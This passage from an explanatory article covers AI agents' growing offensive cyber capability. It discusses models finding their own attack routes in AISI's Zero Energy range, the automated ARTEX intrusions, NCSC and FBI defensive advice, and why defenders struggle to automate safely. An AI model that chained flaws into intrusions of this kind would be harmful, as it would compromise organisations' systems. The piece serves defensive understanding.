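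The NCSC's warning that an attacker can now find a forgotten key in minutes supports the claim that searching takes little effort. It supports the claim about chaining less clearly, because one forgotten key may be enough. The three-hour escalation from a developer token to full control of a cloud system is closer to what Horne describes, since the token was only the start. AISI's Zero Energy range is also closer, because models found their own route through a network that had no planted route.

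Investigators could test the argument directly by recording every weakness in each real attack path and its severity rating before the attack. If paths consisting only of minor weaknesses became more common as agents became cheaper, that would be strong evidence that persistence had made tolerated flaws usable.

### Ranking flaws one at a time

Severity ratings become a poorer guide to what to fix first if agents can easily follow long attack paths. For example, a company might have five possible paths to its payroll server, each made up of medium-rated weaknesses, with four passing through the same technician's account. Restricting that account would close those four paths, while fixing a critical flaw on an isolated test machine would close none. Scoring each flaw's severity separately can't account for this, because the value of a fix depends on the rest of the network.

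Rating every combination of flaws is also impractical for defenders. According to Horne, Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. A thousand flaws make 499,500 pairs. Even if an agent could examine each pair for a dollar, checking one month's flaws would cost about half a million dollars, not including sets of three.

Removing something that many paths share is usually more practical. An attacker on the internet has to start with a person or system they can reach from there, so disconnecting an unnecessary system closes every path that begins with it, including ones nobody has discovered. Limiting what each account can do has a similar effect further inside the network.

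Severity still matters, especially for internet-facing systems, where one critical flaw may be all an attacker needs. The PHP flaws would have been urgent even if no one could have combined them with anything else.

### What agencies advise

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) sets out the agency's response to Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency's first priority is the edge of the network. Organisations should disconnect whatever doesn't need to be on the internet, put many of the remaining systems behind identity checks or private connections, and install patches within hours instead of days.

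The agency also wants them to replace or remove internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an attacker may already have compromised those systems. For the rest of the network, it recommends passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents. Most of this advice is familiar. The main change is that the NCSC wants organisations to follow it much faster, and warns that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

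The NCSC cautions against reading the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet recognised security standards. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. OpenAI had published results for GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, so that lag would put the first comparable open model in early 2027.

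The FBI recommends that organisations contain suspected AI attacks automatically and require human approval for payments, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The first recommendation makes sense because the intrusions took three hours, so an attack that begins at 10 pm could reach privileged access by 1 am, before most offices open. The FBI also lists 102 internet addresses and other traces associated with ARTEX, but attackers can change addresses easily, so the list will probably go out of date sooner than the advice.

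### Attackers, defenders and the cost of mistakes

Defenders are using the same abilities. The British government planned Project DROMOS as a four-week trial of AI for finding weaknesses in its own networks, then expanded it to live systems. The project found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. The government is spending £70 million on a centre to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will initially detect and block attacks.

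The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. They should also have an advantage in memory, because a company can give its agents a complete network map, its source code and a list of accounts, while an intruder has to gather this information piece by piece. A long context window might therefore help a well-organised defender more than an attacker, though many companies don't have an accurate map of their network.

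Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that attackers can still use AI more freely than defenders can. His first reason is that an attacker's agent can usually detect whether an exploit worked, while a defender's agent often has no clear sign of success. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, because a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was supposed to protect, while a failed attack may have almost no consequences for the attacker. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

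The results of *Beyond Success Rate* fit the first part of this argument, since extra spending improved scores on attack puzzles but didn't reliably help agents investigate intrusions.

If a company suffers one real intrusion a year, and its automatic defences wrongly isolate a machine once a week, they will cause 52 false isolations for every real attack. That may be acceptable for a laptop that someone can reconnect in minutes, but it would be much worse for a machine that runs payroll. The NCSC asks organisations to consider how reversible an automated action is, as well as its reach, impact, criticality and predictability. By that standard, a company could follow the FBI's advice on laptops and still require a person to approve taking a central server offline.

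Hurried repairs can also cause failures. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence attributed a November outage at the National Security Agency to patching flaws that AI had found.

Chismon's argument applies less to finding and fixing flaws before an attack. Developers can test a repair on a copy of the program, and if an exploit no longer works, that is a fairly clear sign of progress. AI may therefore help software makers sooner than it helps the people who run company networks. But a fix protects an organisation only after someone installs it, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. The longer the organisation waits, the more time attackers' AI agents have to use that information.
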